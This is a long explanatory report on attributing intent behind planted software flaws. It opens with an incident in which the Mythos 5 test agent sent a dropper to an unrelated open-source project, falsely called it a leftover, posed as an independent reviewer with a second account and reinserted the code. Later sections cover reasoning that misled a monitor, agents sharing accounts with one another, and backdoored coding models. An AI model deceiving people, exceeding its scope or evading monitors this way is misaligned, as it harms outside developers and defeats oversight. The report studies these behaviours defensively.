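In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried the permitted routes and failed. It then found that a machine in the test network contacted GitHub, and looked for a project whose software that machine might download. It chose myNetwork, a small open-source project. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, one of its clues was that the developer's email address used a domain it had already found in the test network's records. The developer had nothing to do with the test. The agent sent him a pull request containing a dropper, a small program that installs other malicious software.

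Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, read the change and warned the maintainer. The agent altered the code, argued with Demir in the project's public discussion, and said that the malicious part was accidentally left over from private testing. "I don't think your warning is fair," it wrote. The agent then used a second account to claim that it had reviewed the change independently and found it useful. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* adds that the agent timed its endorsements to look like separate opinions, according to AISI's summary of the agent's reasoning.

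Demir did not know he was arguing with an AI, and after reading both accounts' replies he began to doubt himself. He ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help assess it, and confirmed it was malicious. The maintainer closed the pull request for security reasons. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

Demir's doubt was understandable, but the second account had given him no new evidence. An endorsement adds to the evidence only if it comes from someone else, and a saboteur with two accounts can use one to endorse the other. The same was true of the accounts that pressed for a new xz maintainer in 2022. Running the code settled the matter because a dropper does something that no legitimate program needs to do. If the agent had submitted a bugdoor, the same test would have confirmed a flaw without disproving the excuse.

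XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the agent called the problem an "honest mistake" and appeared to correct it while trying to add the malicious code again. The second attempt also weakened the agent's excuse, because someone who has left test code in a change by accident has no reason to put it back.

### What the model understood

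In August, AISI could not say when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world. Parts of its reasoning indicated that it had, while others indicated that it thought it was still inside the exercise. According to The Record, the smaller model that Anthropic uses to summarize Mythos 5's reasoning seemed at one point to refuse to continue, writing that it would not help with social engineering or breaking into accounts. AISI took this as support for the view that the main model's reasoning was deceptive. AISI may be right, but the apparent refusal is poor evidence of what Mythos 5 believed about the maintainer, because a summarizer might also refuse if the same plan were part of a mock exercise.

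Anthropic's first public response focused on the testing. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes a company statement that the incident "underscores the need for a broader conversation about how to safely evaluate" such agents. On 23 October, the company and the institute each published an analysis of the model's behavior. By then, Anthropic was calling the episode "a serious failure of alignment", meaning that the model had not acted as its makers intended.

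*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tests whether Mythos 5 attacked because it thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary. The institute's researchers started from a summary made just before the malicious pull request and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider, and let the model continue in a simulation with no internet connection. Separately, they asked it whether going ahead would harm a real person.

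With about four of the additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would do harm and was out of scope. But it continued to prepare or carry out the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it usually stopped, but it still continued in 3 of 25 samples.

Most people would say a person acted knowingly if they admitted that an act would hurt someone and then did it anyway. The experiment supports a weaker conclusion about Mythos 5, because the researchers questioned the model in one continuation of the summary and observed the attack in another. The model had the information and could draw the right conclusion from it when asked. Whether it drew that conclusion while attacking is less clear, because only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning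 about real harm.

Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of argument that they considered plainly invalid. In 90% of its answers, the model cited a file of instructions for Claude in the project's repository as evidence, but many human developers who use Claude keep such a file. In about a third, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so this route must be the intended one, which assumes what it was trying to prove. In 12%, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a fake environment, although the year was 2026.

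All of these errors favored continuing. The researchers found no clearly invalid argument that the maintainer was real, and Mythos 5 made more of these errors than less capable Anthropic models, so lack of ability does not explain them. They call the pattern "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded the model for reaching whatever conclusion let it finish the task. They had no access to the training data that could confirm this and had to rely on the model's own account of its thinking.

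Innocent-looking logs do not prove that an agent meant no harm. Anthropic had investigated other incidents in which a testing partner told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Järviniemi and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that its monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behavior in one of these incidents, because the model's reasoning made the attack look legitimate. In the July case, investigators learned more by comparing the model's reasoning with what it could see and what it did next.

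### Whether newer models have stopped

AISI also built 100 simulated challenges to find out whether the July attack was a one-off. In each, the researchers gave the model a permitted target and a record of failed attempts to reach it, then checked whether the model attacked outsiders. The table shows how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main stated reason when they did not.

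| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

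GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail, so its clean result is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is difficult to interpret because the model correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tools were returning made-up results. It may behave differently when it believes the results are real.

Anthropic and AISI disagree about why the company's later models did so much better. Anthropic suggests that improved training may have helped, according to XenoSpectrum. AISI's researchers accept that possibility but note that the newer models were also much more likely to suspect they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised that suspicion in only 2% of its runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test might not behave well in an ordinary software project.

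### Whose intent it was

AISI concluded that the agent did all this to complete its task. The institute wanted the protected data and Anthropic wanted a capable model, but nobody wanted to put malware into myNetwork. If a defect counts as planted only when a person intended it, this one was an honest error. That classification is absurd, because the agent lied to defend the dropper it had written and tried to put it back.

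Separating purpose from blame makes the problem easier. The code had a purpose, because the agent chose it for what it would do and changed its story to protect the code. Similar facts showed that the March 2024 repair of the xz backdoor was deliberate. It is much harder to decide whether a model can deserve blame, but a maintainer doesn't need to settle that to respond as they would to any other planted flaw.

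In the July attack, the harmful code was the purpose of the change, and the agent misled people to get it accepted. This fits poorly with the claim in the paper *Architectures of Error* that a model's vulnerable code is an unintended side effect of training.

A defender of the paper could reply that the deception was also an unintended side effect of training, since AISI hypothesizes that training may have favored models whose reasoning justifies whatever completes the task. That may explain the behavior, but human motives have causes too, and investigators don't excuse saboteurs because of them.

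The reply is more convincing about intent to harm. If Mythos 5 took the maintainer for a character in an exercise, it meant to plant the code but not to hurt a real person. A hired security tester who breaks into the wrong company by mistake is in a similar position. The defense would be stronger if the model's belief had been reasonable, but AISI's experiments are strong evidence that it wasn't.

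It is also unclear how the law would apply to the incident. The government department that oversees AISI did not immediately respond when The Record asked whether anyone had contacted the police about possible offenses under Britain's Computer Misuse Act.

A human saboteur can now claim "my agent did it without being asked" and cite this incident as a precedent. AISI could show that its own agents had acted without being asked because it had records of all 122 runs, with more than 212,000 messages. A contributor who kept no log would be asking a maintainer to take the claim on trust.

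How believable it is to blame the agent depends on the circumstances. Mythos 5's 60% rate comes from hacking challenges with the safety filters off, and AISI has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. Someone who asked an agent to tidy up documentation would have trouble blaming it for a dropper. The July agent's attack had an evident purpose, because the agent had mistaken the project for a route to its target. An investigator can therefore ask whether the malicious code would have helped with the job the contributor gave the agent. If it helped only the contributor, the excuse is much weaker.

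Even a complete log of one agent's actions may not cover everything done through its accounts. During the same tests, one agent left public messages that offered to cooperate with others working on the challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used these instructions. An account's history can therefore combine the work of several agents, and someone who reads only one agent's log could attribute acts to that agent that it never performed.

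### When suspicion falls on the model

The July agent attacked in pursuit of a task. A model can also write insecure code for reasons unrelated to the user's request, and suspicion may then shift from the person who submitted the code to the company that trained the model.

The security company CrowdStrike raised this possibility in November 2025 with tests of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Its researchers gave the model ordinary programming tasks, then repeated them with added details about the software's intended users or their location. Some details touched on subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers politically sensitive. The researchers ran the model themselves so that filters on DeepSeek's own service would not affect the answers.

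Without any such details, 19% of the model's answers contained a serious vulnerability. When the researchers said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%. In another test, they asked for a website for a Uyghur community center, and the model produced one that exposed users' data to strangers. An equivalent request for a football fan club's website produced less severe flaws. The model also refused 45% of requests that mentioned Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, sometimes after planning the full program.

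CrowdStrike summarized this as an increase of up to 50% in the likelihood of serious flaws. The rise from 19% to 27.2% is 8.2 percentage points, or about 43% in relative terms. It is also one of the most striking results from many combinations, and results chosen because they are striking tend to shrink when someone repeats the test.

There are at least three explanations. DeepSeek could have trained the model to sabotage certain users, but CrowdStrike thought this unlikely and preferred an accidental cause. Chinese rules require AI models to follow the Party's values, and training for that may have taught the model to associate some groups with bad things in general, which then affected the code it wrote. Researchers call this kind of side effect emergent misalignment. *The Washington Post*, reporting earlier CrowdStrike results in September 2025, also raised the possibility that the training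 data contained worse code from places such as Tibet.

The crude pattern counts somewhat against sabotage. A saboteur would gain little from it, because the model still wrote code without serious flaws for the Tibetan control system nearly three times out of four, and any attacker who found the flaws could exploit them. But the same features would make sabotage easy to deny, so they don't rule it out. Comparing Tibet with equally obscure places that have no political significance would help test whether poor training data explains the pattern. Telling deliberate training from an accident would probably take internal documents or a witness from the company.

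These results are weak evidence about the cause of any single flaw. If the Tibet figures are accurate, about 70% of the flawed answers in that group would have been flawed anyway, and nothing in a particular program shows whether it belongs to the other 30%. Serious flaws were about 1.4 times as common in that group, so a contributor who used DeepSeek-R1 for a Tibet-related project would have a slightly better excuse than one who used it for something else. Whatever the reason for the model's behavior, the contributor would be innocent as long as they neither noticed the flaw nor chose the model for its failings.

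### Models that someone has altered

With DeepSeek-R1, nobody outside the company knows whether anyone intended the effect. In other cases the intent is clear because the people responsible announced it. Early in 2025, the software engineer Shrivu Shankar published BadSeek, a demonstration in which he altered an openly available coding model to add a backdoor to some of the web pages it wrote. The model otherwise behaved much like the original. A year earlier, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code in most circumstances but exploitable code when a particular cue appeared in the request. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior.

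Both were warnings by researchers, and they show that a programmer can ask for an ordinary web page, receive a backdoor and pass it on in good faith. The programmer's prompt, messages and later conduct would all be innocent, but whoever altered the model would have planted the flaw deliberately, without knowing which projects it would reach. Neither warning shows that criminals or governments have distributed such a model.

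An investigator who looked only at the project could easily blame the wrong person, because the backdoor might be too purposeful to pass for a coding error and the contributor's name would be on the commit. Thomas and Francillon's rule that an explicit route shows the implementer's intent would still correctly imply a saboteur, but it would be someone the project had never dealt with.

A claim that the model was altered is easier to check than a claim of carelessness. If the contributor still has the model, an investigator can compare the file with the publisher's original and give both versions the same request many times. If only the altered copy produces the backdoor, that would strongly support the contributor's account. Similar backdoors in unrelated projects whose developers used that copy would support it further.

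None of this clears a contributor who knew what the model did. A saboteur could deliberately use an altered model and then pose as its victim, and the comparison would give the same result. The investigator would need to find out where the contributor got the model, why they chose it over the original, and whether they had any sign of the backdoor before they submitted the code.

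## What code review and testing can detect

A maintainer who receives a suspicious change rarely has an agent's log or a model file to examine, and usually relies on code review, automated tests and questions to the contributor. Programmers developed most of these methods to find flaws, and a method can do that very well without providing any evidence of why a flaw is there.

### The "hypocrite commits" study

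In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested whether deliberately flawed changes could get past the Linux kernel's reviewers. They sent patches under false identities and without the developers' permission, according to HotHardware's *Linux Technical Advisory Board Issues Findings On UMN's Shady Kernel Conundrum*. They called the patches "hypocrite commits" and wrote a paper arguing that an attacker could introduce vulnerabilities this way.

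The University of Minnesota experiment involved only five patches from two fake accounts, according to Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, which quotes LWN. One was an ordinary fix that a researcher had sent from the wrong account, and another was harmless because its intended bug did not work. Maintainers rejected the other three, though not always because they had noticed the bug. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board later confirmed that none of the deliberately buggy code had reached the main kernel, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*.

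Three rejections are too few to show that kernel review works. A project that accepted half of all such patches would still reject three in a row one time in eight. The study also tested only whether maintainers would accept bad code, not whether they would recognize sabotage. At least one reviewer apparently did not recognize it and spent time trying to mentor the fake contributor, as a reader pointed out in a comment on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021).

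In April 2021, people at the university sent a new batch of poor patches. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, thought they were part of the same experiment and banned all contributions from the university. The advisory board soon said the new patches appeared to be in good faith, though the LWN reader thought they were so bad that they were "indistinguishable from bad faith". Kernel developers had first helped a deceiver they took for a beginner, then mistaken careless contributors for deceivers. The second mistake is more understandable, because the university's earlier deception had made another one more likely.

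The developers then had to re-examine the university's earlier work. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* reports that they reviewed 435 commits, judged 349 correct and found 39 that still needed fixing. Most of the rest had already been fixed or no longer mattered. The board did not treat the 39 as malicious, though someone determined to find sabotage could have pointed to them. Kees Cook, the board member who announced the results, agreed on the Linux kernel mailing list that a notice describing the university's commits as bad-faith submissions should have separated malicious changes from valid fixes more clearly.

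The board thanked 85 developers for this work, which began in response to five patches and a batch of poor ones. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) added four patches that were missing from the list of patches. A visiting student had sent them from a Gmail address. Nobody had accused the student of anything, but the omission shows that a search by account can easily miss part of a group's work.

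The ethical failure was serious. Wheeler wrote on a security mailing list that the researchers had experimented on people without their consent and before consulting the university's ethics board. The researchers apologized and withdrew the paper, and the university called the project "inappropriately designed". In the LWN discussion, one reader compared the study to the fake phishing emails that employers send to staff, and another replied that somebody in authority approves those exercises. To test how well reviewers recognize sabotage, researchers could seek similar approval from a project's leaders or recruit volunteers to review code outside any real project.

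### How often reviewers notice a flaw

Controlled experiments give a better idea of how many flaws reviewers miss. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them professional developers, to review 160 lines of Java for registering website users. The researchers had put in two flaws. The code wrote users' unencrypted passwords to a log file when the database reported an error, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, a method attackers have long known how to break.

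| Instructions to reviewers | Number of reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the weak protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |

Only one of the 33 reviewers without security instructions found the first flaw. That person worked at a bank that sent staff warnings about this mistake. Others said they had concentrated on the code's structure or had expected someone else to assess its security.

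Braz and colleagues report that asking reviewers to focus on security raised the odds of detection eightfold. The share of reviewers who found the weak protection roughly tripled. Checklists brought no significant further improvement, even when the researchers cut one down to the items relevant to this code.

*Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) summarizes an earlier experiment in which many reviewers who had missed an easy flaw could find it once they knew there was one. Developers therefore have good reason to reread everything a suspect has submitted, as they did after the xz and Minnesota cases. But rereading will also turn up honest errors that the first review missed, and these will look worse than they would have before the suspicion arose.

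*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026) describes an experiment in which each participant reviewed four pieces of code, three of them with planted bugs. The researchers randomly varied the code author's job title and whether a label said that the author had used AI. Only the job title biased the ratings. A saboteur with a trusted position, such as Jia Tan's in the xz project, might therefore gain more from that position than from any statement about AI use.

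Participants in these experiments were not asked why a flaw was there. Reviewers cannot question anyone about a flaw they overlook, so poor detection protects a saboteur before the excuse of AI authorship is needed.

### Reviewing pull requests from AI tools

Many reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, and 61.1% said they demanded more evidence before approving an AI-written pull request than a human-written one. If some doubt remained, 43.9% would block an AI-written change, while 19.4% would block a human-written one. Unclear ownership was also twice as common a reason to pause a review of AI-written code (29.3%) as of human-written code (14.6%).

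Reviewers' actions may differ from what they say. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, cited by Rahman and colleagues, 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision that the researchers had labelled as written by a human or an AI. The label had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a companion paper from the same team, gathers several studies of records from real projects, and their findings are mixed. Zhong and colleagues examined 278,790 review conversations and found that AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human code. But Duma and colleagues found that many AI-generated pull requests got no review, and that automated agents did much of the reviewing on the others. Both results could hold if maintainers closely review the AI-written changes that interest them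 and ignore the rest.

Maintainers also reject many changes without explanation. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarizes a study in which most rejected pull requests from coding agents were closed without any comment on the code. This is a sensible way to save time and keeps the bad code out, but it leaves no exchange that could later help someone decide whether the contributor had been careless or dishonest.

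Maintainers have little time to spare. Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, reports the view of six computing experts that AI has made code easy to write and submit, while a human still has to judge it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, a study of 294 repositories by Afroz and colleagues, estimates that the share of one-time contributors' changes that projects accept is 18.18% lower than a model predicts it would have been without AI. If that model is right, the extra load has already made honest newcomers' changes less likely to be accepted, whether or not any saboteur is among them.

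### Finding backdoors by fuzzing

Most fuzzers test a program automatically by feeding it generated inputs and monitoring it for crashes, but a well-made backdoor does not make the program crash. *ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that monitors for deviant behavior instead.

Testers can look for backdoors by checking whether similar inputs have similar effects. For example, a file server should refuse a thousand wrong passwords in much the same way. If one wrong password makes it open a command shell, the server may contain a backdoor.

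ROSA first fuzzes the program for about a minute and stores a collection of inputs that take different paths through the code. It treats these as examples of normal behavior. It then fuzzes for several hours and compares each new input with the stored one that took the most similar path. The comparison uses two lists of yes-or-no values for each input *x*: *e(x)* records which steps in the code the program took, and *s(x)* records which types of request it made to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. If *H* is the number of positions at which two lists differ, ROSA works as follows:

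1. Find the stored input *r* for which *H(e(x), e(r))* is smallest.
2. Report *x* as suspicious if *H(s(x), s(r))* is greater than zero.

A person then examines each report to see whether the program gave access that it should not have given.

Kokkonis and colleagues tested ROSA, a backdoor-detection tool, on 17 backdoors. Seven were authentic, including four from routers and the one that intruders put into PHP, and a researcher outside the development team had planted most of the others. ROSA found all 17, and successful runs took an hour and a half on average. A person had to check about seven behaviors per backdoor, at roughly two minutes each. STRINGER, the only older tool that still worked, found four of the 17 and produced 44 times as many false alarms.

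ROSA's perfect score needs a small correction because, with its standard starting inputs, the tool never found the backdoor in a Belkin router. It succeeded in seven of ten runs after the researchers supplied inputs aimed at the relevant part of the program. Every failure in the study occurred because the fuzzer never generated the trigger. Kokkonis and colleagues left out the xz backdoor because triggering it requires a private key that no fuzzer can guess in a reasonable time.

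ROSA detects a hidden way in, but a person still has to decide what it was for. Earlier researchers had listed a feature of a TRENDnet device as a backdoor, but Kokkonis and colleagues concluded that it was a harmless workaround for users who had left their login details empty. They also accept that a forgotten debugging feature can be an unintentional backdoor, which ROSA would flag just as it would a deliberate one.

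Like Aitel, they observe that ordinary bug-hunting tools can catch bugdoors, although these are easier to deny than backdoors. Bugdoors that get authentication slightly wrong are harder for such tools to catch, because the program may let the wrong person in without crashing. ROSA's comparison might catch some of these, but its developers did not test that. If a tool finds a bugdoor, the maintainers will probably fix it as an ordinary bug, and the saboteur can still deny having planted it deliberately.

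### What AI systems find, and how often they are wrong

AI models can now search for flaws on a scale that human reviewers could not match. In February 2026, Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown high-severity flaws in open-source libraries. By 2 November, Anthropic's public dashboard listed 37,966 possible vulnerabilities that its models had found. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94.2% of those reviewed.

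That rate applies only to the findings that the firms checked, and Anthropic sends them the most serious ones first. A finding counts as real even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. Another 3,225 findings went straight to maintainers without the outside check. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three totals fell in November because many reported findings had turned out to be duplicates.

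Some of the published findings are logic errors that could serve as bugdoors. One in the chat program Rocket.Chat let an attacker bypass the login and become an administrator. Several in wolfSSL, an encryption library, let an attacker forge certificates or signatures. The dashboard contains no evidence that anyone planted these flaws. It records each flaw's location, type and severity, but not who introduced it or why.

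Automatic labels for malice have been far less accurate. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) examines text that people hide on GitHub to instruct AI agents. Automatic labelling marked 1,019 items as attacks, but human reviewers confirmed only 32 of them, about 3%. Most of the others were plain false positives, and 101 were projects' own instructions to their agents, which resembled attacks because they were phrased as commands. The automatic labelling also missed 11 of the 43 attacks that the reviewers eventually confirmed.

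This study concerns hidden text rather than planted code flaws, so the 3% is not an estimate for bugdoors. The contrast with 94% still makes sense, because a firm can reproduce a flaw by making the program fail but has no similar test for malice. Real attacks are also rare, which raises the share of false alarms. A maintainer who accused people based on these labels would have been wrong about 31 times for every time they were right.

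### Whether planted flaws will have shorter lives

A search that finds accidental errors sooner should also find planted ones sooner, because the search does not depend on who wrote them. But a planted flaw remains useful to an attacker until users install a fix, even after it is found. The May figures below come from a copy of the dashboard's text in a message on Openwall (2026).

| Anthropic's reports to open-source projects | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
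|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic would not release the details. Anthropic now publishes details once a disclosure period ends. The share of flaws with patches has since doubled, but seven out of eight reported flaws still had no known patch in November. Some of those reports were recent, so the final share with patches should be higher.

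The delay in fixing flaws now comes mostly from the human work involved. Anthropic says that human review limits how many findings it can report, and a post on longform.social quotes its statement that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. A saboteur could therefore still exploit a planted flaw for months after someone else had found it. However, VulnCheck's *anthropic glasswing receipts* identified 18 flaws that projects had fixed before Anthropic reported them.

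Faster discovery will probably hinder saboteurs who need access for years, such as spies, more than those who need a flaw for only a weekend. Detection tools would help most if run before a maintainer accepts a change, when a planted flaw has not yet reached any user. No published figures separate planted flaws from honest errors, so nobody has measured whether planted flaws now go undetected for less time.

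Early discovery could also help investigators establish intent. No one questioned Tan's change to libarchive for more than two years. If someone finds a flaw within days, the contributor may still remember the change, and the coding tool's history and server logs are more likely to still exist.

### Proofs that exclude some flaws

For some kinds of flaw, a mathematical proof can make it unnecessary to determine intent. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a company that specializes in such proofs. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated bug-finding project, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026). Claude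 also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

Nobody has to trust the author of a machine-checked proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that a proof checker is a small program that rejects any invalid proof, so it does not matter if an AI model writes nonsense along the way. If a proof shows that a program cannot make a certain memory error, nobody has to trust the program's author on that point either, because neither a saboteur nor a careless AI tool can have left that error in the code.

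EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantees cover only 239 test programs, inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, and a model of one type of processor running Linux. Within those limits, each program will finish normally without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

A proof that a program never crashes would not rule out a secret password or code that wrongly treats a stranger as an administrator, because a program with either flaw still finishes normally. To rule them out, someone would have to state precisely who should have access and then prove that the program gives it to nobody else. That is harder than ruling out crashes, because who should have access differs from one program to the next. The proof also applies only to the compiled program that Claude examined, so a proof about a program built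 from xz's public repository would not have covered the altered release archives.

### Asking contributors to explain their code

In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Hora and Robbes found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI. Some projects also make contributors responsible for understanding, checking and maintaining the code they submit.

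Questioning a contributor is a good way to expose carelessness, because someone who pasted in a model's answer unread will struggle to say why a check is there or what happens when the input is empty. But a saboteur knows what the code does and has had time to prepare an answer. Failing to explain a flaw is therefore slightly more typical of an honest error than of sabotage. A fluent explanation could come from a saboteur or from a competent programmer who overlooked something.

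The rule does more to weaken the excuse. A contributor who has confirmed that they read and understood a change cannot easily claim later that the AI wrote it and they never read it. They can still say they missed the flaw, which the experiment by Braz and colleagues shows is believable for a subtle bug.

A maintainer can also ask where a piece of code came from, why it is necessary and how the contributor tested it. The answers become evidence that someone can check later and may find false. Tan's cover story for the replacement test files in xz is an example of such evidence. Asking does not require accusing anyone, and an honest contributor can answer in a few minutes.

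AI has made written answers to reviewers' questions less reliable. The agent in the July 2026 incident defended its malicious code in the project's public discussion, so a good reply no longer proves that a person understands the change or even wrote the reply. A maintainer could ask for a video call, but few volunteers have time for that, and it would exclude honest contributors who prefer to stay anonymous.

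## What provenance and attestation prove about a change

A contributor can lie when a maintainer asks about a change, but some records don't depend on the contributor's word. Programmers can sign commits, and build systems and registries can issue attestations, which are signed statements about where a package came from. These records are good evidence of which account or machine did something, but much weaker evidence of why.

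### Signed commits

Git lets a programmer put any author name on a commit. The programmer can also sign the commit, using a private key to compute a signature over its contents, including the name, the date and a reference to the previous commit. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key's holder signed the commit and that nobody has altered it since. A rule requiring signed commits would have protected David Miller in 2003, because whoever put his name on the Linux change would have needed his key.

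A commit signature doesn't prove who used the key, or that this person wrote or even read the code. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) counted signatures on 1.03 billion of 5.87 billion commits, or 17.59%. That probably overstates how many programmers sign their work, because GitHub automatically signs commits people make through its website, as *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) points out. For those commits, GitHub vouches that someone was logged in to the account.

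### How a package gets its attestation

A signed commit covers only source code. Build provenance connects the finished package to that source. OpenSSF's *Build Provenance for All Package Registries* (2023), a guide from an industry group for open-source security, describes the process that npm uses:

1. The build service, such as GitHub Actions, gives the running build a short-lived identity token. The token names the repository and the workflow, a file of build instructions.
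2. The publishing tool writes a statement in a standard format called in-toto. It contains a checksum of the package and identifies the source and instructions behind it.
3. The tool creates a temporary pair of keys. Sigstore, a free public signing service, checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to this build.
4. The tool signs the statement, discards the private key and enters the signature in Sigstore's public log.
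5. The registry checks the signature, the log entry and the checksum, then publishes the package with its attestation.

The project doesn't have to keep a signing key that could be stolen. According to npm's *Viewing package provenance*, users can repeat the registry's checks with a single command, and the package's page links to the source commit, the workflow and the log entry. But npm's *Generating provenance statements* warns that provenance "does not guarantee the package has no malicious code". OpenSSF also states that authenticating people and working out their intent are outside its scope.

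SLSA grades builds on three levels. Level 1 requires provenance to exist, and Level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign it. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds, so that one build cannot affect another or access the signing keys. npm's built-in provenance meets Level 2, according to SLSA (2026).

Attackers exploited the difference on 11 May 2026. They got their own code into the release process of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, stole the process's identity token while it was running, and published 84 malicious package files across 42 packages. The attestations correctly named TanStack's repository and workflow, and SLSA calls them indistinguishable from those on legitimate packages. SLSA argues that a Level 3 service would have prevented the attack. It also points out that both runs that published the packages ended in failure, and that standard verification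 tools don't check whether a run succeeded.

### How many packages have one

Attestation is spreading, mainly because registries have automated it. Since July 2025, npm packages have been able to accept releases directly from a named workflow through trusted publishing, which attaches provenance automatically (GitHub, 2025). In December 2025, PyPI, the main registry for Python, reported that 17% of uploads in the past year had included an attestation (PyPI, 2025).

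The share of packages with attestations is much lower. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) examined npm, PyPI, RubyGems and Rust's crates.io, and found that 2.0% to 6.6% of packages had an attestation on their latest version. Both figures can be right because active projects upload often, while many packages have had no release in years.

A missing attestation is therefore no reason for suspicion. A sudden stop by a project that used to provide attestations is more informative, and OpenSSF recommends that registries refuse a release without one from such a project unless the maintainers announced the change beforehand.

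Registries also differ in how much an investigator can learn from them about the uploader. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) reports that npm and crates.io show which account published a release, while PyPI shows a publisher only if the upload has an attestation. Maven Central, the main registry for Java, requires a signature on every file.

### Approval by a second person

SLSA originally concentrated on builds. Version 1.2, which SLSA (2025) released in November 2025, added a source track for how people write and review code. SLSA's *Source* sets out four levels:

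| Source level | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1 | The project uses version control |
| 2 | The hosting platform preserves the history and issues a record of who made each change, when, and under which rules |
| 3 | The platform continuously enforces the project's own rules |
| 4 | Two trusted people agree to every change to a protected branch |

The platform issues these records, so a contributor cannot forge them by typing someone else's name. A verifier checks that the records come from a platform it trusts and that the change meets the required level.

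Level 4 makes it harder for one person to slip in a change alone. But SLSA lists three ways around review that it does not currently address: two reviewers who collude, a reviewer who approves without looking, and a bugdoor. An older SLSA draft, *Source integrity threats*, used two trusted people as a stand-in for the software producer's intent. That is a reasonable way to establish what a project meant to release, but not what the person who wrote a particular line meant by it. In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, most reviewers who had not been told to look for security problems missed the planted flaws, and their approval would still have counted.

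SLSA also allows a project to exempt a trusted robot from the two-person rule if no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. That condition suits a bot that updates version numbers, but a coding agent's behavior also depends on its instructions and whatever it reads while working, so a project that exempted one could merge code that no human had seen.

npm added an approval step to publishing in May 2026. With staged publishing, a new version waits in a queue until a human maintainer approves it with a two-factor login, according to GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026). Maintainers now also have to wait for a malware scan to finish before they can approve it, as GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) explains. The approval shows that a maintainer was present. It doesn't have to come from a second person, so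 a maintainer who works alone can approve their own release.

### Reproducible builds

With a reproducible build, nobody has to trust the original build service. An independent party can build the same source code with the same tools and settings, then compare the result with the published package. If the build is reproducible and the two files differ, something in one of the builds was not in the source. The proof comes from this comparison, even if the rebuilder also signs its result.

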